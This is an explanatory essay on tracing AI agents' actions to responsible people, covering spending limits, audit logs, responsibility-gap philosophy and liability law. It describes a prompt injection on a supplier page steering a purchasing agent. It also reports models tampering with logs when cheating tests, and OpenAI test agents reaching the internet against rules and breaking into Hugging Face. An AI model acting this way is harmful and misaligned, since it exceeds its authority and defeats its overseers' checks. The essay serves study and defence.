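The protocol is a vendor's design, and the paper gives no results from using it. But a company could add a running total to its own order system without buying anything from ChainIT. Deciding what to add up is harder. A separate limit for each agent is not enough. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents, warns that several agents can divide up spending while each stays within its rules. Kurady and colleagues add that aliases and duplicate accounts make the totals wrong however good the records are. The company could therefore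 keep one total for the fourth-floor move, one for Maya and one for each agent, and stop any order that would push one of them over its limit.

How the system combines its rules also matters. *AESP* (2026), another proposed payment protocol, keeps daily, weekly and monthly totals for each agent, including money reserved but not yet spent. But when several policies apply to an agent, AESP approves a payment if any one of them allows it. If an administrator added a policy for urgent office moves and forgot to include a monthly limit, all 12 orders would pass under the new policy.

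A mistake caused by an outdated spending limit is harder to correct when the seller is another company. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a procurement agent checks its $20,000 limit only at the start of several days of negotiation and misses a cut to $10,000. It agrees to a price above the new limit, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

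### A web page that redirects the agent

Suppose instead that the agent places only one order, for $4,000. While comparing desks, it reads an approved supplier's web page that contains text aimed at AI agents rather than customers. This text, a prompt injection, steers the agent towards desks that cost twice as much as similar ones elsewhere. The log entry looks just like the earlier ones. It correctly names Maya, because the agent used her grant, but she never wanted the expensive desks.

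Security engineers call this a confused-deputy problem. The deputy is a program that has authority from one party and is manipulated by another into misusing it. The supplier has no right to spend Maya's budget, but the agent does, so the supplier only has to influence the agent. If someone had stolen the credential, the auditor might notice that the request came from an unfamiliar machine. Here the agent used its own credential on its usual machine. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth confirms that a token is valid and has the necessary permissions, but can't prevent this kind of misuse.

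A tool can be a confused deputy too. Otsuka and colleagues describe servers that give agents many tools, all of which run with the server's own permissions. An attacker may be able to use a normally harmless tool, such as a product lookup, to do something that the server's permissions allow but the agent's user could not do.

One defence is to separate information from authority. Zhou and Zhang argue that text an agent retrieves may inform its decisions but does not gain authority because the agent has read it. The agent can use a supplier's page to find the width of a desk, for example, but not as approval for a larger budget. To enforce this, software has to track where each piece of information came from. One system in their survey, ToolFence, checks the source of sensitive values before it allows an action. The order system could similarly require that the payee's bank account come from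 the company's list of approved suppliers and the number of desks from Maya's request.

This would stop a web page from changing the bank account, but probably not from selling Maya an overpriced desk. The agent is supposed to choose a desk partly based on what suppliers write, and a persuasive description can't be sharply distinguished from an injected instruction. A maximum price per desk would work better, because it applies whatever the agent has read.

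To detect the redirection afterwards, the auditor needs to know what the agent read before it placed the order. Otsuka and colleagues point out that each tool often logs an agent's actions separately, with nothing to link them to the user's request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to log an agent's inputs, its actions, the plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. The company should store a copy of each page the agent reads, since the supplier could delete the text the next day. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because the text that misled the agent may also have influenced what it says.

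With a stored copy of the page, the auditor could report that the agent acted under Maya's grant, that she had not asked for expensive desks, and that the supplier's text probably caused the choice. The order log alone would have supported only the first finding.

### What makes a log trustworthy

Tracing an incident back to a person depends on the log being accurate. Someone could change an entry after the event, or an action could leave no entry at all, and these problems need different remedies.

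Signatures and hash chains reveal changes to log entries. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone changed order 8805 from $4,000 to $400, its hash would no longer match the one in the entry for order 8806. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party. The hashes in a rewritten log would not match the ones the outside party holds.

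Neither method detects a missing entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. A hash-chained log kept by the software that ran the agent flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. If the purchasing agent's software never wrote an entry for order 8807, it could still sign and chain the other 11, and every check would pass. The auditor would find the gap only by comparing that log with the order system's. Invoices and bank statements are even better for this comparison because other companies produce them.

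The agent should also have no way to alter the log. OpenAI reports that some of its models, when they cheated on tests, tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs. The purchasing agent can write to a separate log server where it can add entries but not change or delete them. The people who administer the agent should not administer that server, because they may have their own reasons to edit the log.

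*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) combines these requirements in a definition of non-repudiation for agents. The organisation first decides which kinds of action it must account for. For every action of those kinds, the log must contain an entry that ties together the agent's identity and the action's inputs, outputs and place in the order of events. If anyone, including the agent's operator, later changes one of these, a checker must be able to reject the entry and locate the change. In their American concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to achieve this and how to link each action to a human's authorisation.

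A shared task number connects the entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that the unit of harm is a sequence of actions, so an audit system should preserve the order of what the agent read, which policy the system checked and whom it consulted. All 12 desk orders have the number T-3307, so the auditor can add them up with one search. The same number should appear in the records of `price-compare` and any other sub-agents. If each new team on the calendar had started a separate task, the auditor would have found 12 orders of $4,000 with different task numbers and had to connect them through grant 5210.

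When several companies' agents work on one task, the Singapore Consensus makes the operator of the coordinating system responsible for keeping the logs consistent. That operator may still struggle to put events in order because, as Kurady and colleagues note, computers' clocks disagree, messages arrive late and some outside tools produce no records. They also want companies to keep original data, because nobody can recover what a program has deleted. In Maya's case, this means saving the moving calendar as it looked on 10 November. If facilities staff later removed the nine extra teams, the auditor might never learn why the agent had placed 12 orders.

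### Testing 100 actions

Stojan's contributed VentureBeat article, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (2026), cites a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by the security vendor Arkose Labs. Only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose has a commercial interest in that result, and a company can learn more by testing its own records before an incident occurs.

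The auditor draws 100 past actions at random and tries to trace each to a person, using only the records. Each trace has four links: from the action to a credential, from the credential to an agent, from the action to a grant, and from the grant to the person who made it. If the company records each link 95% of the time, and the gaps are independent, the share of actions that the auditor can trace is:

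**0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81**

About 81 of the 100 traces succeed, even though each link on its own looks reliable. To trace 95 of them, the company would need to record each link 98.7% of the time.

Gaps often occur together. One unregistered agent, for example, might lack all four links. If the same five actions accounted for every gap, 95 traces would succeed, but only 80 would if no action had more than one gap. The auditor should therefore note which link failed and for which agent. Twenty scattered failures suggest careless record-keeping throughout the company, while five failures from one agent suggest that IT staff should start with that agent.

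Only about 2% of the agents' actions spend money, delete data or send something outside the company, so a random sample of 100 would include about two of them. It would be better to draw all 100 from these consequential actions. The auditor should pick them from order records, bank statements and sent mail instead of the agents' own logs, because a sample from the logs would miss any action that left no entry.

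A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If 81 traces succeed, the true share of the company's consequential actions that can be traced is probably between 72% and 87%. If all 100 succeed, up to 3% could still be untraceable.

All 12 desk orders would pass this test, so the auditor should also add up the spending under each grant and ask who approved the total. For grant 5210, the auditor would find that nobody had approved it.

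### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 shows how attribution can fail at first and then succeed. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out their sequence and which credentials the intruder had touched. But it did not know which model had powered the agents, and the disclosure does not name who was running them. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

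The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities and did not know the agents had reached Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing yet connected that activity with Hugging Face.

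The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when they compared records. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The next day, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It also notes that the companies' first accounts described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, so agreeing on who was responsible did not settle exactly what had happened.

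An agent identifier would probably not have helped Hugging Face much, because agents that break in with stolen credentials have no reason to present one. The two companies instead traced the incident by comparing the detailed records each had kept. Neither company's records were enough alone, and Hugging Face could not have known whom to ask.

The trace had reached a company but not yet a person. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that investigators should start with what OpenAI's staff and managers decided instead of with why the models behaved as they did. From OpenAI's disclosures, they put together this sequence:

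| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was posting on an improvised message board and had reached the internet against the rules | Did not shut it down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported agents scanning the research network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Agents had gained administrator access to an internal system | Fixed part of the problem and resumed the tests |
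| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face; OpenAI had not yet made the connection | Stopped the tests after making the connection on 20 July |

OpenAI's report focuses more on the models. It describes misaligned behaviour in "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible test tasks and messages between agents that drew them away from their goal. The two explanations are compatible. Engineers need to know why the models behaved this way to train better ones, but the decision to resume testing on 7 July is more useful for accountability because someone made it and can explain it.

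The public record, which comes largely from OpenAI, gives the date of that decision but does not name the person who made it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an outside review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had worked. An investigator with access to OpenAI's internal messages could probably find out who approved the restart and what that person had been told about the alert two days earlier.

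## The argument that the accountability chain is structurally unsound

Some critics of agent identity schemes think there would still be some harms for which no person could fairly be held responsible, even if every agent had its own identifier, every grant were on file and every log were complete.

A structural gap in the accountability chain would remain even after two more common complaints were resolved. One is that a company gives three agents the same API key, which it can fix by following existing advice. The other is that no widely used token carries a verifiable list of agents from one company to another, but a new standard could provide such a list.

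The record of the 12 desk orders was complete, but nobody had chosen to spend $48,000. A limit on the total would have forced somebody to make that choice. The case therefore supports only the claim that a complete record does not guarantee an answerable person. It does not support the stronger claim that, for some harms, no combination of limits, approvals and job descriptions could make anyone answerable.

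Even the modest claim usefully tempers some of the enthusiasm for registries. An article on Singapore Law Watch argues that a registry would provide a clear chain from an action to a human who can answer for it. IMDA is more cautious and accepts that agents' autonomy may complicate responsibilities that companies have tied to fixed workflows. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified legal person, so it treats the gap as one that better infrastructure could close.

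### Which of the five gaps are permanent

Otsuka and colleagues make the stronger claim. They identify five gaps, call them "boundary conditions, not engineering backlogs", and say that more engineering alone will not close them. Their own list of remedies supports this for some of the gaps much better than for others:

| Gap | What they say is missing | Is it a limit in principle? |
|---|---|---|
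| Intent | A way to verify that an agent's reasoning is its own and not an attacker's | Possibly |
| Recursive delegation | A protocol that proves each grant, and logs that different companies can compare | Mostly no |
| Identity integrity | A way to tie a credential to one running copy and to detect hijacking | No for copies; hijacking raises the intent problem again |
| Governance and enforcement | Better monitoring, checks that match the risk, and easier registration | Partly, because some aims conflict |
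| Operating cost | Measurements of what verification costs across many agents | Unknown until someone measures it |

The intent gap is the best candidate for a structural flaw in the accountability chain. Suppose an attacker's text takes over an agent, which then copies confidential records out of a database. A sealed area of the chip can prove that the agent's code is unmodified, and a cryptographic proof can show that the agent had permission to open the database. Both proofs are correct, but neither reveals the attack. SVIP, a newer method, uses a model's internal states to show which model produced an answer, but it can't show whether an attacker influenced those states.

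This extends the objection that credentials authenticate the container and not its content. However, Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically. Accountability also doesn't always depend on such proof. Maya's company can accept responsibility for an order without knowing why the agent placed it, just as it can refund a customer before finding out which employee made the mistake.

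Part of the governance gap is a conflict between investigation and privacy. An investigator needs to link events across agents and over time, while privacy requires keeping those events unlinked. Encryption can hide what a credential contains, but a log still shows when an agent asked for verification and from whom. If a company's agents began contacting a rival's legal department every day, an observer might guess that a merger was under way. Better tools can reduce this conflict but not eliminate it.

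The argument that checking agents takes too much work depends on how agents interact. If every agent dealt with every other, 40 agents would form 780 pairs and 400 agents would form 79,800, so ten times as many agents would need about a hundred times as many checks. Most pairs never interact, though, and nobody has established how much work it takes to check those that do.

Only the intent gap and part of the governance gap therefore look like limits in principle. Otsuka and colleagues recommend research on all five gaps, so their conclusion that "more engineering alone will not close the gaps" leaves room for research, new rules and human judgement to close some of them.

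### The responsibility gap

The philosophical argument for the stronger claim is much older than today's agents. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control and know enough about. With an ordinary machine, the instructions divide that responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

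A machine that learns while it operates upsets this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Such errors are unavoidable, since the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

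Maya's agent fits the pattern if it buys stools when she asked for chairs. The vendor trained the model without knowing about her request, the developer wrote general instructions, and Maya never mentioned stools. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to agents, noting that there are users, developers, deployers and third parties, and none of them has complete control, which makes it hard to blame one individual.

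However, complete control is a very demanding standard. Maya's director does not completely control Maya either, but could still be at fault for giving her too high a spending limit. And if no one person is to blame, several people may each be partly to blame.

Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict a machine's behaviour statistically. It may know, for example, that 97% of its lifts perform within 1% of the optimum. He rejects this reply because a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors. But a manufacturer that knows how often its lifts fail can warn customers, pay for insurance or decide not to sell them. Matthias accepts that it might be responsible for selling a dangerous lift without a proper warning, though he treats this as a separate issue. It may be the main issue for AI agents, because people do control the decision to deploy them.

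An agent without an owner is a harder case. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI that trades stocks through bank accounts it controls itself and could keep running for a long time without human oversight. A registry that rejects any agent with no link to a person would prevent some of these cases, but it would not help if the person died or the company closed while the agent kept trading.

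### Königs's reply

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. He doubts that such gaps are common or important.

Königs's main example is an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not have predicted or controlled its exact movements, but she is clearly responsible because she was careless. She would also be responsible if she had known that the risk was high, or had wanted to hurt someone. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when everyone involved took reasonable care. Königs challenges those who worry about gaps to say when that happens and why the machine's autonomy then excuses people.

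On this view, someone at Maya's company was probably at fault for the desks. Kurady and colleagues have described the mistake of giving an agent a limit for each order but none for the total. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes a similar point about published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. Companies that deploy agents now know, or ought to know, that this happens. A company may have a good excuse if it is the first to suffer a new kind of failure, but not if many others have already suffered it.

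Königs also argues that the remaining gaps would do little harm. He says people would still have reasons to be careful, because they could be blamed, punished or asked for compensation if they were careless. This is his response to the usual worry that people will stop being careful if nobody can hold them responsible. He adds that it might be fair to require people to pay for damage even if they don't deserve blame for it.

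If the company had set a total limit, tested the agent and checked a sample of its orders, and the agent had still bought the stools, it would be reasonable to call the purchase an accident. Matthias describes a similar case without a learning machine, in which a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost.

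Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that troubles nobody. This dispute is largely about words, because Königs had already said that if a gap had to be a problem by definition, he would conclude that responsibility gaps do not exist.

People might also agree in advance to answer for harm that isn't their fault. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether someone can take responsibility for AI-caused harm just by declaring it. A supervisor who signs for an agent at a handover makes such a declaration. The signature can create a duty to investigate, explain and apologise, but because it doesn't give the supervisor more control, treating it as an admission of fault would recreate the moral crumple zone.

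*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and replaces it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The distinction helps in judging identity records, because they can supply missing knowledge but not missing control.

The main weakness of Königs's reply is that his engineer works alone. He sets aside the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. He expects some of his conclusions to carry over, but an agent's order can involve a vendor, a developer, an administrator, a user and a supervisor, each of whom took reasonable care over a small part.

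### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

A 2026 theorem claims to prove that responsibility can disappear in such a group. Blanchette, who reports deriving the same result independently, credits it to Tibebu. The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem treats responsibility as a total of 100% to divide among the people and AI agents involved. A fair division has to satisfy four rules, or axioms:

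| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those who affected the outcome receive a share | The HR assistant gets no share for the desks |
| Foreseeability bound | A share cannot exceed the probability that its holder could have given the outcome beforehand | If Maya could have foreseen it with a probability of 20%, her share is at most 20% |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share is more than trivial | The company can't give 1,000 parties 0.1% each |
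| Completeness | The shares add up to 100% | Nothing is left over |

The theorem applies to mixed cycles, which are loops of influence that contain at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, the treatment model advises a physician, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model.

Each AI agent also has two autonomy scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of its behaviour that comes from its own policy rather than from human direction. Epistemic autonomy is the share of its beliefs that others cannot predict. Multiplying the two scores gives the agent's compound autonomy, and the theorem uses the lowest compound autonomy in the loop.

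The central step is a lemma, or supporting result. Under this lemma, no member of the loop can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 minus that autonomy. Suppose the loop has three members and the lowest compound autonomy is 0.8:

```
largest share for each member = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
largest total                 = 3 × 0.2 = 0.6
responsibility left over      = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4
```

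At least 40% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The problem is worse if two of the three members are AI agents, because they can take up to another 40% and cannot bear any consequences. The third member, the only person, receives at most 20%.

For a loop of *n* members, the shares can reach 100% only if the autonomy is no higher than **1 − 1/n**. The limit comes from the smallest mixed cycle:

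| Members of the smallest loop | Highest autonomy at which the shares can reach 100% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

If Maya's company extended the three-member loop to five by adding two employees, with each member passing work to the next, the five shares of 0.2 would add up to 1. The gap would disappear even though nobody understood the agents any better. But in practice, adding people to a process usually makes it harder to work out who was responsible.

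### Whether human approval creates a cycle

The theorem does not apply to arrangements in which influence runs only one way, however autonomous the agents are. The grants run one way, from Maya to `purchasing-17` to `price-compare`, but `price-compare` sends its results back. If Maya reads them and changes her instructions, she is part of a loop.

Approval creates an even smaller loop. When the purchasing agent asked the head of procurement to approve the last desk order, the answer determined what the agent did next. The two therefore form a mixed cycle, and with only two members its autonomy limit is just 0.5. Human approval, the most common safeguard, thus brings the agent within the scope of a theorem that may not apply to unsupervised agents.

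The theorem partly addresses this. An agent that needs approval acts less independently, so its executive autonomy should be lower. In the medical example, the physician reviews the recommendations, and the lowest compound autonomy is 0.175, far below the three-member limit of 0.67. Approval would create a gap only if the reviewer had little influence, as when a supervisor accepts every request within eight seconds. That result is sensible, but the 0.175 is illustrative and was not measured in a real hospital.

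The company could also break the loop by having the head of procurement place each approved order personally, so that the agent would not find out until its next task. The theorem poses no barrier to accountability in a similar example, where elected officials review AI-written material before acting and send nothing back during the same decision. But this change would not make a head of procurement who spent eight seconds on the order any better informed.

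The theorem's treatment of transparency also depends partly on how autonomy is defined. The theorem implies that better explanations cannot remove a gap unless they reduce the agent's autonomy. Suppose the least autonomous agent in a three-member loop scores 0.9 on both kinds of autonomy. Its compound autonomy is 0.81, which is above the limit. If it starts showing people its plans in advance, its epistemic autonomy might fall to 0.7 and the product to 0.63, which is below the limit, even though the agent is still free to do everything it did before. By the theorem's own arithmetic, telling people more before an agent acts can help.

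### Responsibility for unlikely harm

The foreseeability axiom is much stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. Suppose a warehouse manager lets an untrained employee drive a forklift, with a 1% chance that someone will get hurt that day. If someone does, the manager's share of the responsibility can be at most 1%. If the driver knew the risk, the driver's share is also at most 1%, and at least 98% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. This example involves no AI, and the axiom leaves a similar gap after almost any unlikely accident, including those caused by obvious carelessness.

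This also undermines the claim that a fair division always exists below the autonomy limit. The argument for that claim requires the members' probabilities of foreseeing an outcome to add up to at least 1, but in the forklift case they add up to 0.02.

Liability generally requires that a person could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the precise way it happened, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. An agent's unpredictability is therefore a poor excuse, because it is part of the risk that the deployer should have considered. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) accepts that unpredictable agents make it harder to attribute harm to a particular human, but denies that this prevents regulators from holding companies responsible. Strict liability, where it applies, does not require foresight of the particular harm.

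The completeness axiom is also open to doubt, because one person's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's. If two guards each leave the same gate unlocked, both may be fully to blame for the burglary. The theorem also divides responsibility only among individual people and agents, not groups such as Maya's employer. According to the accompanying explanation, the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if the only requirement is that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

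### A gap in the proof

The proof has a more basic problem in the lemma that limits what each member can foresee. An agent with a compound autonomy of 0.8 supposedly reveals at most 20% of the information about its actions. Information cannot increase as it passes along a chain, so the proof concludes that other members have at most 20% of the information about the outcome, and therefore that they can foresee it with a probability of at most 20%.

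The last step does not follow. Suppose the purchasing agent chooses the cheapest supplier nine times out of ten. Maya can give "the cheapest supplier" a probability of 0.9 even if she knows nothing about what the agent is considering today. She is then well within the information limit, but her foresight is far above 0.2. If all three members of the loop know the agent's habits, their shares could total up to 2.7, more than enough to reach 1.

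The full proof in the appendix doesn't add an assumption that closes the gap. It uses the definition of epistemic autonomy to justify the claim that others can predict the independent part of an agent's action with an accuracy of at most 1 minus the agent's epistemic autonomy. But that definition limits information, not accuracy. Someone with no information about an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision will still guess correctly half the time.

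The appendix even contains an inequality that shows what is missing. In words, it is:

**probability of foreseeing the outcome ≤ how often the outcome happens anyway + an amount that depends on information**

With no information, the second term is zero and the limit is 0.9 in Maya's case. The first term then drops out of the final result without explanation. Assuming that the outcome is rare could avoid this problem, but then the gap would come from the outcome's rarity, as it did with the forklift, rather than from the agent's autonomy.

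An earlier step also fails, because a person can know little about an agent's actions overall and still know a lot about the ones that matter. Suppose the agent makes ten independent yes-or-no choices, each equally likely to go either way, and Maya knows two of the answers in advance. She has 20% of the information about its actions, but if the outcome depends only on one of those two choices, she can foresee it with certainty.

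The theorem's arithmetic is correct if one accepts the lemma, but the proof does not establish the lemma. The accompanying computer experiments do not establish it either. They generated 3,000 random systems of five people and five agents, and in every case a deficit appeared exactly when autonomy exceeded the limit. No other result was possible, because the deficit formula is a rearrangement of the formula for the limit. According to the write-up, the experiments test only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet measured the autonomy scores in a working deployment.

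Published responses are scarce. Blanchette treats the impossibility theorem as proven and uses it to interpret court cases about criminal risk scores, discrimination by algorithms and medical decisions. According to Blanchette, institutions in each area had to decide without being able to establish what had caused the signals in front of them. That may be true of those cases, but the theorem does not explain why.

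### Earlier decisions and scarce attention

Other critics reach similar conclusions without claiming a mathematical impossibility. Tech Policy Press' *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* describes an "oversight fallacy", in which organisations review a system's outputs after the important decisions have been made. Many troubling outcomes occur when a system works as designed. The head of procurement could review each desk order carefully without seeing that the mistake was the missing total limit. An identity record can cover this if it also names whoever chose the limits, but most interim advice focuses on the agent and its current permissions.

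Much like Nguyen and colleagues, an AIhub article warns that blaming a system's "autonomous nature" distracts from human decisions. It also describes an "accountability vacuum", in which an agent's ability to act outpaces the means of attributing responsibility and putting things right. Because the gap is one of speed, a company can reduce it by slowing the agent down.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives an economic reason to expect the accountability gap to persist. An additional AI action may cost almost nothing, but accounting for it properly requires someone to examine that particular case. Organisations therefore tend to add a human reviewer who preserves the appearance of responsibility. Better identity records make each investigation quicker, but someone still has to read them, question people and decide what was fair.

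Suppose 1% of the 20,000 daily actions by the company's 40 agents led to a dispute, and each dispute took an hour to resolve. The company would need 25 people working eight-hour days to resolve them all. Six people could handle only 48 disputes a day, about as many as ten agents would generate.

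## What the law adds to an identity record

The desk suppliers will want their $48,000 whether or not Maya's company has decided who was at fault. The auditor's record names Maya as the person who granted the authority and the head of procurement as the supervisor. Neither owes the suppliers anything, because the company was the buyer and an employee who orders goods in an employer's name does not normally become a party to the contract.

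An identity record is evidence that can help a court establish what happened, but nobody has to pay unless a separate legal rule requires it. The registry entry gives the procurement department a duty within the company. It would create a debt to a supplier only if someone had also agreed to one, for example by signing a personal guarantee. Payment records have a similar limit. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Google's payment protocol can show what each party saw in a disputed purchase but does not help when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

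Having no record does not protect the company either. If the purchasing agent had used a shared key and kept no log, the suppliers could still produce the orders, the delivery receipts and earlier invoices the company had paid. A corporation can be liable for its staff's wrongdoing even when nobody knows which employee did it, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law article on identifying AI agents.

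### Who pays for the desks

The suppliers' claim depends mainly on the law of agency, in which an agent is a person or firm that can make commitments for a principal. Software is not a legal person, and existing US law does not allow courts to hold an AI agent itself responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A court might therefore apply agency rules by analogy or treat the purchasing agent as a tool the company used to make its own contracts, and the company would probably have to pay in either case.

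Agency rules bind a principal to an agent's actions in two main situations. The agent has actual authority if the principal gave it permission, and apparent authority if the principal's behaviour led the other side reasonably to believe that it had permission. There is a good case that each desk order had actual authority, because it cost less than $5,000, went to an approved supplier and had the head of procurement's approval. The company could argue that nobody involved had the power to commit $48,000 in total, but the suppliers saw only an established customer ordering in its usual way.

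Arbel and colleagues cite a US decision under which outsiders generally don't have to ask about the limits of an agent's authority unless something should make them suspicious. Twelve orders in under seven hours might be suspicious if one supplier received them all, but not if twelve suppliers received one each.

By contrast, the company's records show that the agent had no actual authority to place the $4,900 order for chairs from the barred supplier. Whether the company must pay depends largely on whether it had told the supplier about the ban, and an agent registry would not record whether it had.

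The company's behaviour after 30 November matters too. If it learns about the desks and keeps using them, a court may find that it has ratified the purchases, or accepted them after the event. The finance director should therefore contact the suppliers before anyone unpacks more desks.

### Careless employees and missing limits

An employer is also liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability would add little to the suppliers' claim for the price of the desks, because the contracts already cover it. But suppose the agent, following a careless instruction from Maya, had also assured a desk maker that the company would need another 100 desks, and the maker had bought timber for them. The maker could claim from the company for Maya's carelessness without finding out which copy of the agent sent the message.

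The wrong must be connected with the employee's job. Arbel and colleagues cite a 1995 California decision that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's sexual assault, because the assault was outside the scope of employment. Software is not an employee, which raises another difficulty. If the agent had invented the assurance and every employee had been careful, the desk maker would have to persuade a court to treat the message as the company's own statement or the agent as something like an employee. Legal scholars have explored the employee analogy, including Lior in a 2020 article included in Raji and Bashir's literature review, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026).

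A negligence claim requires that someone owed a duty of care, broke it and caused the loss. Suppose an outside consultant set up the agent's spending checks and left out a limit on the total. The company wants to recover the $36,000 it spent on the nine orders that Maya had not expected. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that the burden of an available precaution has to be weighed against the seriousness of the harm. US lawyers often write this as a formula:

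**A precaution is reasonable if its cost < probability of harm × size of harm**

If there was a 10% chance of such an overspend, the expected loss was $3,600. Adding a running total would have cost only $2,000, so leaving it out was careless. Unlike the foreseeability axiom in the responsibility theorem, this test does not cap the consultant's share at 10%, so the consultant could owe the full $36,000. But courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the company might do better to rely on its contract with the consultant.

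Identity records are more useful in a negligence case than in the suppliers' claim, because they can show who chose the agent's limits and which version of its instructions it followed. But an outsider can often sue the organisation for poor supervision without identifying a particular copy of the agent. A supervisor's name in the registry does not prove negligence, which gives supervisors some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

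### Defective software and joint liability

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay even if nobody was careless. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this liability to software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when deciding whether it is defective. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

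The directive would not help with the desks, because it compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, and the company's loss is purely financial. It might help someone whose home assistant deleted the family photographs. That person would need to identify the product and probably its version, but not the particular copy that was running.

When several parties are jointly and severally liable for the same loss, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court found the consultant 75% responsible for the company's $36,000 loss and the agent's vendor 25%, but the consultant was bankrupt. The vendor would owe the company $36,000 under joint and several liability, but only $9,000 if each party owed its own share. Countries and US states differ on when each rule applies.

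Courts have occasionally imposed liability without knowing which party was responsible. Arbel and colleagues describe a Brazilian paternity case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit paternity. The court ordered both to pay child support.

| Route | What the claimant must show | Does the claimant need to identify the individual agent? |
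|---|---|---|
| Agency | The company gave the agent authority or appeared to | No, only to link the order to the company |
| Vicarious liability | An employee did wrong in the course of work | No |
| Negligence | A person or organisation took too little care and caused the loss | Not always, but its records can show what went wrong |
| Product liability | A defective product caused harm of a kind the law covers | Usually only the product and version |
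| Joint and several liability | Two or more parties are liable for the same loss | No, only the parties |

### What courts have decided

The best-known case is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, a passenger booked a flight, and the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held that customers need not check one part of a website against another, as Vonk (2026) recounts in *When your agent promises something that is not true*. The passenger needed to know whose website it was, but not which model had written the answer. The decision does not bind other courts, though PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators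 and insurers are making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invent.

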